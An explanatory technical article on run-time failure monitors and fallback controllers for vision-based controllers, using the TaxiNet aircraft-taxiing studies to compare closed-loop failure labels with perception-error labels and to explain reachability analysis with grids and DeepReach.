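# Run-time failure monitors and fallback controllers for learned vision-based controllers

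## Vision-based control and the aircraft taxiing example

A vision-based controller turns camera images into steering or other commands, using at least one component trained on examples. Researchers have used such controllers to drive cars, fly drones and taxi aircraft. The trained component can misread a scene, and the vehicle may then steer into danger. To guard against this, a failure monitor runs while the vehicle moves. The monitor is a classifier that sorts images into safe and unsafe. When it flags an image as likely to lead to an accident, a fallback controller takes over.

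Three papers from the University of Southern California develop this safeguard in stages. *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (Chakraborty and Bansal, 2022) gives a method for finding images that lead the whole system to fail. *Detecting and Mitigating System-Level Anomalies of Vision-Based Controllers* (Gupta, Chakraborty and Bansal, 2023) trains a monitor on such images and adds a fallback controller. *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal, 2024) extends the search to more conditions and adds a statistical guarantee. All three test their methods on a small aircraft taxiing along a simulated runway.

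### From camera image to command

*Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer, 2020) describes a taxiing controller small enough to follow from end to end. A camera on the aircraft's right wing takes one colour picture per second, at 200 by 360 pixels. Software crops out the sky and the aircraft's nose, converts the rest to greyscale at 128 by 256 pixels, and divides it into 128 square boxes. It then averages only the 16 brightest pixels in each box, producing an 8 by 16 pixel image in which the painted lines stand out. Finally, it shifts the brightness so that the average pixel is halfway between black and white, which helps the network handle different lighting.

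A neural network with 32 hidden units turns those 128 numbers into two estimates, the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading angle. The rest of the controller is a handwritten formula that multiplies each estimate by a constant and adds the results to get a rudder command. The aircraft moves, the camera captures a new stretch of tarmac, and the process repeats. This cycle is called a closed loop because each command changes the next image.

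The design works well in ordinary conditions. Julian and colleagues ran 400 simulations with four kinds of cloud cover and times of day between 9 am and 3 pm. After 20 seconds, the aircraft was never much more than a metre from the centreline. They were cautious about drawing conclusions from this because real taxiways have skid marks, puddles and paint spots.

Nobody told the network what a centreline is. It learned a link between patterns of pixels and positions from its training images, and that link can break when the scene changes. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, distinguish several ways in which this happens:

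- The same things can look different, because of fog, nightfall or a faulty camera sensor.
- Familiar objects can have unfamiliar attributes, as when a pedestrian detector trained in summer meets people in winter coats.
- An object can belong to no category that the model has, such as a dog crossing the road in front of a model trained without dogs.

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions a network was trained in and those it is used in. The network's output does not reliably reveal the shift, because the network can be wrong with high confidence.

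Ferreira and colleagues argue that a monitor should not simply flag unfamiliar images, because some unfamiliar images are harmless and even the best vision models make mistakes on familiar ones.

### Three parts and a switch

The safeguard consists of the original controller, a failure monitor and a fallback controller. Gupta and colleagues do not change the original controller. The monitor receives the same camera image as the controller and returns 1 (unsafe) or 0 (safe). If it returns 0, the original controller's command goes to the vehicle; if it returns 1, the fallback controller controls the vehicle.

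The switch applies this rule to each image separately, so the original controller resumes control as soon as one image is classified as safe. The fallback might be a slower but safer navigation program, a full stop or a human operator.

Most of the computation happens before run time. In a simulator, the researchers compute the backward reachable tube, the set of starting states from which the vehicle would enter a forbidden state under its own controller. They label each image by whether the camera was in that set when the image was taken, and train the monitor on the labeled images. At run time, the monitor's only input is the image.

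### A trusted controller behind a complex one

The arrangement is much older than the learned controllers it now protects. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, called it the Simplex architecture and had factory software in mind. They describe a research department that improved a production process and demonstrated the improvement on a pilot plant. The line manager refused to install it because the last attempt to modify the control code had shut down the whole process.

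Standard practice at the time was to run copies of a program on several computers and use the majority output. This doesn't protect against design errors, because every copy has the same ones. It also makes upgrades awkward. A new program installed on a minority of the computers is always outvoted, and once it is on a majority, any bug in it brings down the system.

Sha and colleagues proposed analytic redundancy, in which two controllers may behave differently so long as both satisfy a stated set of requirements, much as an oxygen mask and a pressurised cabin both keep passengers alive. They also separated safety requirements, which rule out states that involve damage or injury, from performance requirements such as fast response and accurate tracking. A simple backup controller can therefore be useful even if it is slow and clumsy, provided that it is safe.

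Crenshaw (2008) describes Simplex as combining two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other. By 2012 engineers had applied it to remote-controlled cars, pacemakers and avionics, according to *S3A* (2012). *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) allows the complex controller to be a neural network or a human pilot. Its example of a backup is the predefined roll-and-pull manoeuvre in Auto GCAS, a system that keeps aircraft from flying into the ground.

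A decision module chooses between the two controllers. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) gives one version of the test the module uses. The module checks whether the physical system could reach a forbidden state if the complex controller acted for one more control interval and the safety controller acted from then on. If so, the module must switch to the safety controller immediately. A system that starts in a recoverable state and passes this test at every step stays recoverable.

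However, the safety controller and the decision module must work correctly. This requirement is reasonable in the classic design, and *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) describes both components as certified in advance.

Learned vision makes that condition much harder to meet, because the decision module needs the vehicle's position, and the position estimate comes from the same network that may be failing. Ferreira and colleagues point out that traditional safety monitors are often designed on the assumption that this estimate is reliable.

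Extra sensors offer a way around the problem. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes a taxiing demonstration by Collins Aerospace. The monitors estimate the aircraft's position from GPS, inertial measurements and conventional line detection, and can make the aircraft slow down or stop. To provoke failures, the team trained the steering network only on morning images and ran it at 4 p.m. The monitors intervened to keep the aircraft safe, but Cofer still asks whether engineers can build monitors and backups that are easier to verify than the network itself.

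The Southern California papers instead train a classifier to judge the camera image directly. This needs no extra sensor for monitoring, but the decision module is now a neural network, far larger than the one it checks. Engineers can measure how often it errs, but they lack the proof of correctness that Simplex relied on. The condition for switching back is also looser than in some recent Simplex designs. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), the complex controller regains control only when the system is both safe and stable, whereas Gupta and colleagues return control after a single unflagged image. Research on Simplex continues, and *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) extends the idea from control to perception.

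### The TaxiNet aircraft

TaxiNet refers to more than one network. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020) studies a version whose main requirement, set by Boeing, was that the aircraft always stay within 1.5 m of the centreline. The Southern California papers use the version from *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021), which kept the 8 by 16 pixel input of Julian and colleagues but used a new steering law.

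The aircraft is a Cessna 208B Grand Caravan in the flight simulator X-Plane. Three numbers describe its state: $p_x$, the distance from the centreline in metres, positive on one side and negative on the other; $p_y$, the distance along the runway; and $\theta$, the heading in degrees away from the direction of the centreline. The aircraft rolls at a constant speed $v$ of 5 m/s, and its state changes according to

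$$\dot{p}_x = v\sin\theta, \qquad \dot{p}_y = v\cos\theta, \qquad \dot{\theta} = u,$$

where a dot means rate of change and $u$ is the rate of turn. With the nose pointing straight down the runway, $\sin\theta$ is zero and the aircraft does not drift sideways. At 30 degrees off it drifts at 2.5 m/s, enough to cover 5 m in two seconds. (Chakraborty and Bansal printed the sine and cosine the other way round in 2022. Read literally, with heading measured from the centreline, that would send a perfectly aligned aircraft straight off the side. The 2023 and 2024 papers have the equations as above.)

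The network looks at the image and estimates the distance from the centreline and the heading. A hat marks an estimate, to keep it apart from the true value. The steering law is

$$u = \tan(-0.74\,\hat{p}_x - 0.44\,\hat{\theta}).$$

The tangent comes from Katz and colleagues, where the expression in brackets is the steering angle. The rate of turn is the speed times the tangent of that angle, divided by the distance between the front and back wheels. The speed is 5 m/s and the distance is 5 m, so the two cancel numerically, leaving only the tangent.

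Suppose the aircraft is 5 m from the centreline on the positive side and points parallel to it. If the network estimates both values correctly, the steering angle is −3.7 degrees and the aircraft turns back towards the centreline at about 3.7 degrees per second. The turn slows as the heading changes, because the heading term begins to cancel the distance term.

Now suppose there is a painted strip 8 m out on the same side, and the network mistakes it for the centreline. It reports a distance of −3 m. The steering angle becomes +2.2 degrees, and the aircraft turns away from the true centreline. The steering formula is working correctly, but its input is wrong. The distances in this example are invented, but Chakraborty and colleagues found the network steering towards a side strip in morning light.

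Distance along the runway can affect the steering command even though it does not appear in the steering law, because the camera sees different markings at different points. Lighting and weather also change the image, and the 2024 paper varies the time of day (morning, evening or night) and the sky (clear or overcast). An aircraft in the same position can therefore receive a different command in the evening than in the morning.

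What counts as failure is simple. At Grant County International Airport, whose code is KMWH, the aircraft fails if it is 10 m or more from the centreline:

$$|p_x| \ge 10\ \text{m}.$$

The 2023 and 2024 papers call the 10 m limit the runway width, but it is half the width, since the edges lie 10 m to either side of the centreline. The limit is far more lenient than Boeing's 1.5 m, so an aircraft that weaves 6 m from the centreline is taxiing badly but has not failed. In the terms of Sha and colleagues, 1.5 m is a performance requirement and 10 m is a safety requirement, and the monitor checks only the safety requirement.

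### Recall, accuracy and false alarms

An image is truly unsafe if the aircraft, starting from the state at which the camera took it, would run off the runway under TaxiNet within a set time. The 2023 paper looks 8 seconds ahead and the 2024 paper 10. The monitor can be wrong in two ways. It can miss an unsafe image, or it can raise a false alarm, a flag on an image from which the original controller would have stayed safe. Here is an invented set of 100 images:

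| | Flag | No flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly unsafe | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Truly safe | 12 | 68 | 80 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

Recall is the share of unsafe images that the monitor flags, which is 18 out of 20, or 90%. Accuracy is the share of all images that it sorts correctly, which is 86 (18 unsafe and 68 safe) out of 100, or 86%. The monitor raises false alarms on 12 of the 80 safe images, or 15%.

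Accuracy alone can be very misleading, since a monitor that never raised a flag would score 80% on these images without detecting any failures. High recall alone isn't enough either. A monitor that flagged every image would have 100% recall, but the original controller would never control the aircraft.

Gupta and colleagues prioritize recall and want a monitor that raises an alarm when it is uncertain. This is sensible when a missed failure can send the aircraft onto the grass and a false alarm only slows it down. But a false alarm can also be a safety problem if it stops the aircraft on the runway. Cofer's demonstration has two safety requirements for the aircraft, which are to stay on the runway or taxiway and to avoid stopping on the runway unnecessarily.

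## Why a perception error is not the same as a system failure

Recall and false alarms both depend on which images count as unsafe. One simple rule is to call an image unsafe when the network makes a large error on it. Gupta and colleagues instead call an image unsafe if the aircraft would go on to leave the runway. The aircraft can stay on the runway despite a large error or leave it without one, so the two rules can label the same image differently. A monitor learns whichever rule its training labels follow.

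### Two ways to label an image

A perception error is the difference between the network's estimate and the true value. For TaxiNet it has two parts, $\hat{p}_x - p_x$ in metres and $\hat{\theta} - \theta$ in degrees. Computing it requires the image, the network and the true values of $p_x$ and $\theta$, but not the aircraft's speed, the steering law or the position of the runway edge.

Closed-loop failure depends on all of those. Let $\pi$ be the vision-based controller and $\mathcal{O}$ the failure set. Let $\zeta(\tau)$ be the state that the vehicle reaches $\tau$ seconds after starting from state $x$, under conditions $d$ such as the time of day, with $\pi$ in control the whole way. The starting state is unsafe if

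$$\zeta(\tau) \in \mathcal{O} \quad \text{for some } \tau \in [0, T],$$

where $T$ is the horizon, 8 or 10 seconds in these papers. If $S(x,d)$ is the image that the camera takes in state $x$ under conditions $d$, the unsafe images are

$$\mathcal{I}_{\text{unsafe}} = \{\, S(x,d) : x \text{ is unsafe under } d \,\}.$$

An image therefore takes its label from the state, which has some consequences that are easy to overlook.

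Every state on the way to an accident is unsafe, so a monitor usually has a sequence of unsafe images to catch.

An image can also be unsafe even when the network interprets it correctly. The network may make an error two seconds later, when a confusing strip of paint enters the view, or the aircraft may already be too close to the edge for any estimate to prevent a failure.

Finally, the definition works for controllers that have no perception error to measure. Gupta and colleagues allow $\pi$ to be a single network that maps pixels directly to commands. Such a network never estimates a position, so there is no estimate to compare with the true position, but we can still check whether the vehicle enters the failure set.

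### A harmless error and a fatal one

The argument for the closed-loop definition assumes that the monitor is meant to prevent accidents, and that a large perception error can leave the vehicle safe while a small one can cause an accident. If so, a monitor trained to spot large errors will raise false alarms on some images and miss small errors that can cause accidents.

The taxiing equations are simple enough that we can test the claims about large and small errors with invented numbers. The steering angle is still in degrees, but its tangent gives the rate of turn $u$ in radians per second.

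Start the aircraft on the centreline, pointing straight down the runway, and suppose the network's distance estimate is always 4 m too low. It reports −4 m when the true distance is zero. The steering angle is −0.74 × (−4) = 2.96 degrees, so the aircraft turns towards the positive side. For small angles the equations combine into

$$\ddot{p}_x \approx -0.065\,(p_x - 4) - 0.44\,\dot{p}_x .$$

This is the equation of a damped spring whose resting point is 4 m from the centreline. The aircraft is 2.6 m off the centreline after 8 seconds and 3.1 m off after 10. Its offset peaks at 4.02 m and then settles at 4 m, where the network outputs zero and the steering angle is therefore zero. That breaks Boeing's 1.5 m requirement, but the aircraft never comes within 5 m of the edge.

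The aircraft now starts 9.5 m from the centreline with its nose pointing 10 degrees outward. If the network estimates both values correctly, the steering angle is −11.4 degrees. The aircraft drifts outward for another second or so while it turns, reaches 9.93 m, and comes back. If the network underestimates the distance by 3 m, the steering angle is only −9.2 degrees, so the aircraft turns more slowly, crosses 10 m after about 0.9 seconds, and peaks at 10.05 m.

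The table gives these cases and two more, all from integrating the full equations except for the first row, which uses the small-angle version.

| Start | Error in estimated distance | Furthest from centreline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the centreline, parallel | 4 m too low, constantly | 4.02 m | Safe |
| 9.5 m out, 10° outward | None | 9.93 m | Safe |
| 9.5 m out, 10° outward | 3 m too low | 10.05 m | Fails |
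| 9.5 m out, 10° outward | 3 m too high | 9.85 m | Safe |
| 9.5 m out, 12° outward | None | 10.08 m | Fails |

No threshold on the size of the error can flag the fatal 3 m error without also flagging the harmless 4 m error. A threshold below 3 m flags both, one between 3 m and 4 m flags only the harmless error, and one above 4 m flags neither.

The direction of a perception error matters as well as its size. If an aircraft near the edge overestimates its distance from the centerline by 3 m, it turns back harder and ends up safer than it would with perfect vision. If errors are labeled only by size, this one gets the same label as an equally large underestimate that puts the aircraft on the grass.

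In the last row, the aircraft fails with no perception error. Chakraborty and Bansal found the same thing in simulation. They computed the unsafe states for TaxiNet and for an imaginary network that always estimates the position correctly. The imaginary network still had unsafe states, and all of them were also unsafe for TaxiNet. The likely reason, given by Katz and colleagues, is that an aircraft near the edge and pointing away from the centreline runs out of time to turn.

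The example that ends in failure is fairly weak, though. Only 12 cm separates the safe outcome from the failure, and the aircraft was in serious trouble before the network made any mistake. An underestimate of about 2 m would have been enough to cause the failure, but only because so little room was left. Small errors are dangerous when the margin is small, but an aircraft that starts near the middle of a 20 m wide runway has plenty of margin.

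Other vehicles have less room for error. Chakraborty and Bansal also studied a wheeled robot that steers through offices by choosing points to drive towards. Near furniture, it had to choose those points very precisely. In some of their simulations, the robot didn't turn quite enough to get around an obstacle and hit the corner of a table or the legs of a chair.

### The same argument for other robots

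Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022) argue in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* that roboticists should ask how a model's drop in accuracy on unfamiliar data affects the whole robot, which uses the model repeatedly in a feedback loop. Machine learning researchers usually ask how large the drop is.

A delivery drone's vision system may fail to detect an unfamiliar breed of bird far away, or it may miss a nearby tree. Both are missed detections, but missing the tree is much more likely to cause a collision. At high speed, a single missed detection can make it impossible to avoid an obstacle. In road traffic, according to *Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), even an egregious failure carries little risk if it does not affect the safety of the car's planned motion.

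Sinha and colleagues also distinguish sporadic errors from persistent ones. A drone may tolerate an occasional bad reading, but if engineers train its vision model on daytime images and fly it at night, the readings will be bad for the whole flight. They ask how many missed detections in a row will cause a failure, and how a monitor could predict the failure in time to prevent it.

If the constant 4 m error in the taxiing example lasts for one second and then disappears, the aircraft strays only about 0.4 m from the centreline. A label based on one image's error can't distinguish this from an error that lasts all the way down the runway, because the image is the same in both cases. A closed-loop label can distinguish the two cases because it depends on everything that follows the image.

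*On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (2018) trained a varied set of networks to drive in a simulated city and compared each network's prediction error on recorded images with how well it drove. The correlation was weak. Some networks with very low error drove catastrophically, and some with fairly high error drove well.

Error measurements may still be useful despite this result. The same study found that errors on images from side-facing cameras predicted driving quality better than errors on the forward camera alone. It also looked for measures better suited to driving than the usual mean squared error. Some of the objections to component-level monitoring apply only to crude error measures, which can be improved.

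Sinha and colleagues similarly say that an estimate of the model's uncertainty is an important first step but is not enough to monitor the robot as a whole. They want a measure of uncertainty that reflects how well the whole system will perform.

### Three rival ways of labelling the runway

The Southern California group compared its closed-loop labels with three alternatives. Gupta and colleagues tested two in 2023, and Chakraborty and colleagues added the third in 2024.

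Under the prediction-error definition, an image counts as a failure if TaxiNet's error on it exceeds a threshold. Chakraborty and colleagues compared the aircraft states flagged by this threshold with the states from which the aircraft actually leaves the runway, and the two sets didn't match. The simulated aircraft taxied safely from one flagged state, but left the runway from another state where the error was too small to be flagged. They suggest that in the safe case the rest of the controller handled the network's errors along the way. Changing the threshold changed where the mismatches occurred but didn't eliminate them.

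One method detects failures by comparing estimates from five versions of TaxiNet, each trained from different random starting weights. An image counts as a failure if the variance between the estimates exceeds a threshold. The idea is that separately trained networks should give different estimates for images that none of them handles well. In one corner of the map, all five gave similar but wrong estimates, so the method missed those states. Near the middle, where the aircraft was safe, their estimates differed and caused false alarms. The result also depended heavily on the threshold.

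**SCOD** (Sketching Curvature for Out-of-Distribution Detection) needs only one trained network. Before run time, it records which small changes to the network's weights would have affected its outputs on the training images. At run time, it finds which changes would affect the output on the new image. If these point in very different directions from those recorded in training, the image is atypical, and SCOD treats it as a failure. SCOD matched the real failures better than the other two alternatives, but it still represented them poorly, especially in the left half of the map.

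These comparisons support the claim that the labels differ, but they are much weaker evidence that closed-loop labels make a better monitor.

The maps use the closed-loop labels as ground truth, so any other method can only match them or do worse. That is reasonable if one already accepts that outcomes are what matter, but then the comparison can't also be used to argue that they are.

Both papers also present their results mostly as pictures. Neither gives the share of states on which two methods disagree, or the recall or false alarms for any of the alternatives. Both report that detectors trained on the prediction-error labels showed the same problems as the labels, but they omit those results "for brevity", although this is the comparison a reader would most like to see. Neither paper explains the units of the prediction-error thresholds (0.3, 0.45 and 0.6) or how metres and degrees combine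 into one number.

A more convincing experiment, which neither paper runs, would train one monitor on each kind of label, adjust them to raise the same number of false alarms, connect each to the same fallback controller, and count how often the aircraft leaves the runway.

Earlier work from the same group also suggests that the two kinds of label overlap quite a lot. Chakraborty and Bansal mapped TaxiNet's errors for aircraft 160 m along the runway and noticed a "striking resemblance" to the map of unsafe states. When the aircraft is near the edge and facing outward, little of the runway is in the camera's view, so the network makes large errors where they are most dangerous. A monitor trained to find large errors would catch many of those failures. How many it would miss elsewhere is an open question that the published maps don't settle.

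### A label for one controller, one speed and one horizon

Safety clearly concerns outcomes, but an outcome depends on the whole system. A closed-loop label therefore applies only to the system that produced it, and changing any part of that system can make the label wrong.

Whether a perception error causes a system failure depends partly on the steering law. In the example that ends in failure, the network underestimates the distance by 3 m and the aircraft reaches 10.05 m. Doubling the steering law's weight on heading, from 0.44 to 0.88, would make the aircraft straighten up sooner and peak at about 9.9 m, so the same image and the same network error would no longer lead to a failure.

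The horizon can change a label too. Suppose an aircraft is 6 m from the centreline, pointing straight down the runway, and the network mistakes a line on the shoulder, 11.5 m out, for the centreline. The aircraft drifts slowly towards that line. It is 9.6 m out after 8 seconds, crosses the edge just after 9, and is 10.3 m out after 10. The image at the start is therefore safe with the 2023 paper's 8-second horizon but unsafe with the 2024 paper's 10-second horizon. The longer horizon gives two more seconds of warning, but more images count as unsafe.

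Speed has a similar effect. In the model of Katz and colleagues, the rate of turn is proportional to speed, so a faster aircraft follows the same path over the ground but reaches each point sooner. At 6 m/s instead of 5, the drifting aircraft crosses the edge after about 7.5 seconds, so the image is now unsafe with the 8-second horizon as well.

If the network's estimate from an image is 3 m too low, changing the speed or the steering law does not change that error. An engineer who has measured the network's errors once can therefore keep using the measurements until the network or the conditions change.

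Computing new closed-loop labels may take less time than this suggests, at least for a controller like TaxiNet. Chakraborty and Bansal took 6.5 hours to compute the unsafe states for the aircraft, and most of that time was spent rendering images and running the network on them. A new steering law doesn't change those images or the network's estimates, so engineers could reuse them and repeat only the final calculation. They would still have to retrain the monitor on the new labels. If nobody thinks of a steering update as a change to the vision system, they could miss this step and not notice that the monitor is no longer valid.

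Sinha and colleagues point out that reliability requirements make closed-loop failures extremely rare, even when learned components often make mistakes. A fleet of real vehicles would therefore produce plenty of perception errors to learn from but very few accidents. Closed-loop labels mostly have to come from a simulator, so any difference between the simulator and the real world carries over into the labels.

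### Error bounds that come from the closed loop

Defenders of component-level monitoring can best reply by accepting that outcomes are what matter. They can then work backwards from the outcome to find which perception errors the system can tolerate, and check the component against those limits.

Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, do this with a perception contract. The contract gives, for each true state $x$, a set $M(x)$ of estimates that the vision system may return. It also refers to a set $R$ of safe states in which the vehicle should remain. The contract must meet two conditions:

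- Conformance: in every state in $R$, and in all the conditions that the contract covers, the vision system's estimate really does fall within $M(x)$.
- Correctness: if the vehicle is in $R$ and the controller acts on any estimate in $M(x)$, the next state is also in $R$.

If both conditions hold, a vehicle that starts in $R$ never leaves it. This conclusion is stronger than a closed-loop label, because the label covers only 8 or 10 seconds.

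A contract for the taxiing aircraft would set error limits that depend on the aircraft's position and heading. It could allow an error of 4 m near the centreline but much less near the edge when the aircraft is pointing outward, and it could limit underestimates more strictly than overestimates. Such a contract can handle both the harmless and the fatal examples, which are a problem only for a single threshold applied everywhere.

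Contracts also suit large systems. Miao and colleagues note that a specification lets engineers test a component by itself and design the parts separately. One team can prove that the steering is safe as long as the estimates stay within the contract, while another checks that the network meets the contract. If the steering law changes, the first team has to repeat its proof, but the second team's measurements of the network are still valid. Researchers have designed planners and controllers around such bounds, including those in *Safe Output Feedback Motion Planning from Images via Learned Perception Modules* (2022) and *VISION-SLS* (2026).

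*Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) derives the requirement automatically. The method first checks that the rest of the system would be safe with perfect perception. It then computes the weakest assumption about the network's outputs that keeps the system safe, so that it doesn't rule out any behaviour unnecessarily. At run time, a monitor checks the network's outputs against this assumption, which comes from a requirement on the whole system.

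A contract is difficult to use at run time because $M(x)$ depends on the true state, which the vehicle doesn't know. Miao and colleagues therefore invert the contract. Given an estimate, they find all the true states that could have produced it, and the controller acts on the most dangerous of them. If TaxiNet reports a distance of 6.5 m and the true distance could be anything up to 9.5 m, the aircraft steers as if it were 9.5 m out. In the fatal example, that is enough to keep it on the runway.

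The method was tested on simulated cars that keep to their lane and follow another vehicle, in several kinds of weather. In 45 scenarios where the original system had violated its safety requirement, the correction kept the car safe in 33 (73%). It lengthened task completion time by only 2.8% on average. Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023), in *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, used a similar idea to land a quadcopter safely on a pad where a controller without it had failed.

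Miao and colleagues suggest that the car failed in the remaining 12 scenarios because the conformance condition didn't hold. They had learned the set of possible true states from data, and the actual state was sometimes outside it. Engineers can often prove correctness from equations, but conformance depends on how a deep network handles every image it receives, and so far researchers can only check it on examples. A bound that holds for all the morning images may fail in the evening, and the vehicle can't measure the error directly because it doesn't know its true position.

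## Finding closed-loop failures with reachability analysis

A closed-loop label depends on what the aircraft does after the camera takes the picture, so labelling thousands of images requires working out thousands of outcomes. Searching directly through all possible images for dangerous ones is impractical, because a colour image of 200 by 360 pixels contains 216,000 values and almost every combination of them is noise that no camera would record. Chakraborty and Bansal point out that it is hard even to define which combinations count as real images.

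The aircraft's state consists of only three numbers, and for a given time of day and weather, each state determines one image. Chakraborty and Bansal therefore search over the states and render the image for each one in a simulator.

Katz and colleagues had trained a generative network to imitate the camera and verified the controller against it, but failures found this way are only as accurate as the imitation. Other researchers had used falsification, which means simulating one run after another until the vehicle fails. It works with any simulator, but it is slow and can miss rare failures.

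### Replacing the camera and network with a table

The method begins by turning the camera, the network and the steering law into a table of states and commands. For each state $x$ and set of conditions $d$, the researchers:

1. place the aircraft in X-Plane and render the image $S(x,d)$;
2. run TaxiNet on the image to get its estimates of distance and heading;
3. put the estimates into the steering law and record the rate of turn.

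This gives a policy $\hat\pi(x,d) = \pi(S(x,d))$, which maps a state to a command. The policy can't be written as a formula, because $S$ includes X-Plane's rendering of the runway. But standard reachability software needs the vehicle's dynamics only at points on a grid of states, so it is enough to sample the commands at those points.

### The value function and its equation

The next step is to measure how close the aircraft comes to failing. Let $l(x)$ be the signed distance to the failure set, which is positive outside the set and negative inside it. On the KMWH runway it is

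$$l(x) = 10 - |p_x|.$$

The value function $V(x,t)$ is the smallest signed distance that the aircraft reaches between time $t$ and the horizon $T$, if it is in state $x$ at time $t$ and the vision-based controller steers throughout:

$$V(x,t) = \min_{\tau \in [t,T]} l(\zeta(\tau)).$$

An aircraft that gets as far as 9.93 m from the centreline has a value of 0.07 m, and one that reaches 10.05 m has a value of −0.05 m. The backward reachable tube is the set of states where $V$ is zero or negative.

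Following every trajectory separately would give $V$, but an equation gives it for all states together. Its name is the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman variational inequality:

$$\min\{\,D_tV(x,t) + H(x,t),\;\; l(x) - V(x,t)\,\} = 0, \qquad V(x,T) = l(x),$$

$$H(x,t) = \nabla V(x,t) \cdot f(x,\hat\pi(x)).$$

Here $f$ is the right-hand side of the taxiing equations, the rate at which each part of the state changes. $\nabla V$ is the slope of $V$ with respect to each part of the state. The Hamiltonian $H$ is therefore how fast $V$ changes because the aircraft moves, and $D_tV$ is how fast $V$ changes with time at a fixed state. Their sum is the rate at which $V$ changes along the aircraft's trajectory.

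If the closest approach to the edge is still to come, $V$ stays constant as the aircraft moves towards it, and the sum is zero. If the aircraft is at its closest approach now, $V$ equals the present distance and $l - V$ is zero. Neither term can be negative, because $V$ can't exceed the present distance or fall as the aircraft moves. It can't exceed the present distance because the minimum includes the present moment, and it can't fall because the minimum covers fewer and fewer moments. At $T$ no time is left, so the condition there sets $V$ to the present distance.

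Suppose the aircraft holds a heading of 30 degrees outward, so it drifts towards the edge at 2.5 m/s. The table gives $V$ in metres.

| Distance from centreline | No time left | 1 s left | 2 s left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 10 | 7.5 | 5 |
| 2.5 m | 7.5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 5 m | 5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 7.5 m | 2.5 | 0 | −2.5 |
| 10 m | 0 | −2.5 | −5 |

The column for no time left is $l$. Each value in the other columns is the smaller of the present distance and the value one second later, at the position the aircraft drifts to. From 5 m, the aircraft drifts to 7.5 m, where the value with 1 s left is 0. The present distance is 5, so the value at 5 m with 2 s left is 0. With 2 s left, every position from 5 m outward is in the tube.

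The equation gives the same answer. In this example $V = 10 - p_x - 2.5(T-t)$, so $D_tV$ is 2.5, the slope in $p_x$ is −1, and $H$ is −1 × 2.5 = −2.5. Therefore $D_tV + H$ is zero, and $l - V$ is positive when $t < T$.

If the nose points 30 degrees inward, with the aircraft 9 m out and 2 s left, the aircraft is closest to the edge at the start, so $V = l = 1$ and $l - V$ is zero. $D_tV$ is also zero, and $H$ is −1 × −2.5 = 2.5, so the smaller of the two terms is again zero.

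Each entry in the table reuses an earlier one, a technique called dynamic programming. The method therefore works with only one image per state, without following an aircraft for the full two seconds.

### A million grid points or a neural network

Chakraborty and Bansal used a grid with 101 points on each axis, covering 22 m of runway width, 150 m of length and 56 degrees of heading. That makes about 1.03 million states, spaced 0.22 m apart across the runway, 1.5 m along it and 0.56 degrees in heading. Gupta and colleagues used the same number of points, looked 8 seconds ahead, and computed 12 tubes for three runways, two times of day and two kinds of sky.

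A grid becomes impractical as the number of axes grows. A fourth axis with 101 points would raise the total to about 104 million. Chakraborty and colleagues therefore switched to DeepReach, a method published by Bansal and Claire Tomlin in 2021, which stores the value function in a neural network. The network takes a state, the conditions and a time, and returns an approximate value $\tilde V$. It never sees a correct answer in training. The loss measures how badly its output violates the equation:

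$$\big|\min\{D_t\tilde V + H,\;\; l - \tilde V\}\big| + \lambda\,\big|\tilde V(x,d,T) - l(x)\big|,$$

where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the condition at the horizon. (The 2024 paper leaves out the bars around the first term. That is presumably a slip, since training would then push the term as far below zero as it could.) The states where $\tilde V$ is zero or negative form the neural reachable tube.

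The network has three layers of 512 neurons with sine activations. Chakraborty and colleagues trained it on about a million sampled states with a 10-second horizon. Time of day and sky are inputs, so one network covers all six combinations of the two. They tried to cover all five runways with one network, but training became unstable, so they trained a separate network for each.

### What the search costs

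Computing the neural tube took about 15 hours. Training took 2 hours, and rendering images and running TaxiNet took most of the rest. Chakraborty and colleagues put the grid method at 19 hours for the same conditions, and a million separate simulations at about 70 days. The table also includes the 2022 figures for the aircraft and the indoor robot.

| | Aircraft, one set of conditions (2022) | Aircraft, six sets of conditions (2024) | Indoor robot (2022) |
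|---|---|---|---|
| Grid tube | 6.5 hours | 19 hours | 6.5 days |
| Neural tube | – | 15 hours | – |
| Separate simulations, estimated | 67.5 days | 70 days | about 11,000 days |

The neural version performs only slightly better than the grid because the sky and the time of day don't change during a 10-second run and have only six combinations. A grid method can therefore handle them with six ordinary three-dimensional tubes. A network should have a larger advantage when conditions vary continuously or the vehicle has more state variables.

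Each separate simulation takes about 6 seconds of computing because it renders new images all the way down the runway. Computing the 2022 reachable tube took about 23 milliseconds per grid point.

The comparison with 70 days overstates how much time the tube saves, because it assumes a simulation from each of a million states, and a classifier can learn from far fewer labels. Gupta and colleagues trained theirs on 240,000 images. Direct simulation would have labelled those images in about 17 days at 6 seconds each, against a little over 3 days for 12 tubes at 6.5 hours each. That is a fivefold saving, whereas comparing 70 days with 6.5 hours for a single tube suggests a factor of 250. Chakraborty and Bansal's 2022 estimate of 67.5 days also doesn't match the roughly 100,000 starting points they mention, which would take 7 days at 6 seconds each. The estimate would fit a million points.

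They also argue that random simulation struggles to find unusual failures, and report that it took 145 runs on average to find one particular kind. At 6 seconds a run, that is less than 15 minutes, so random search can find such a failure quickly. But the tube shows how far the dangerous region extends, which a single crash doesn't.

### Painted strips and night-time runs
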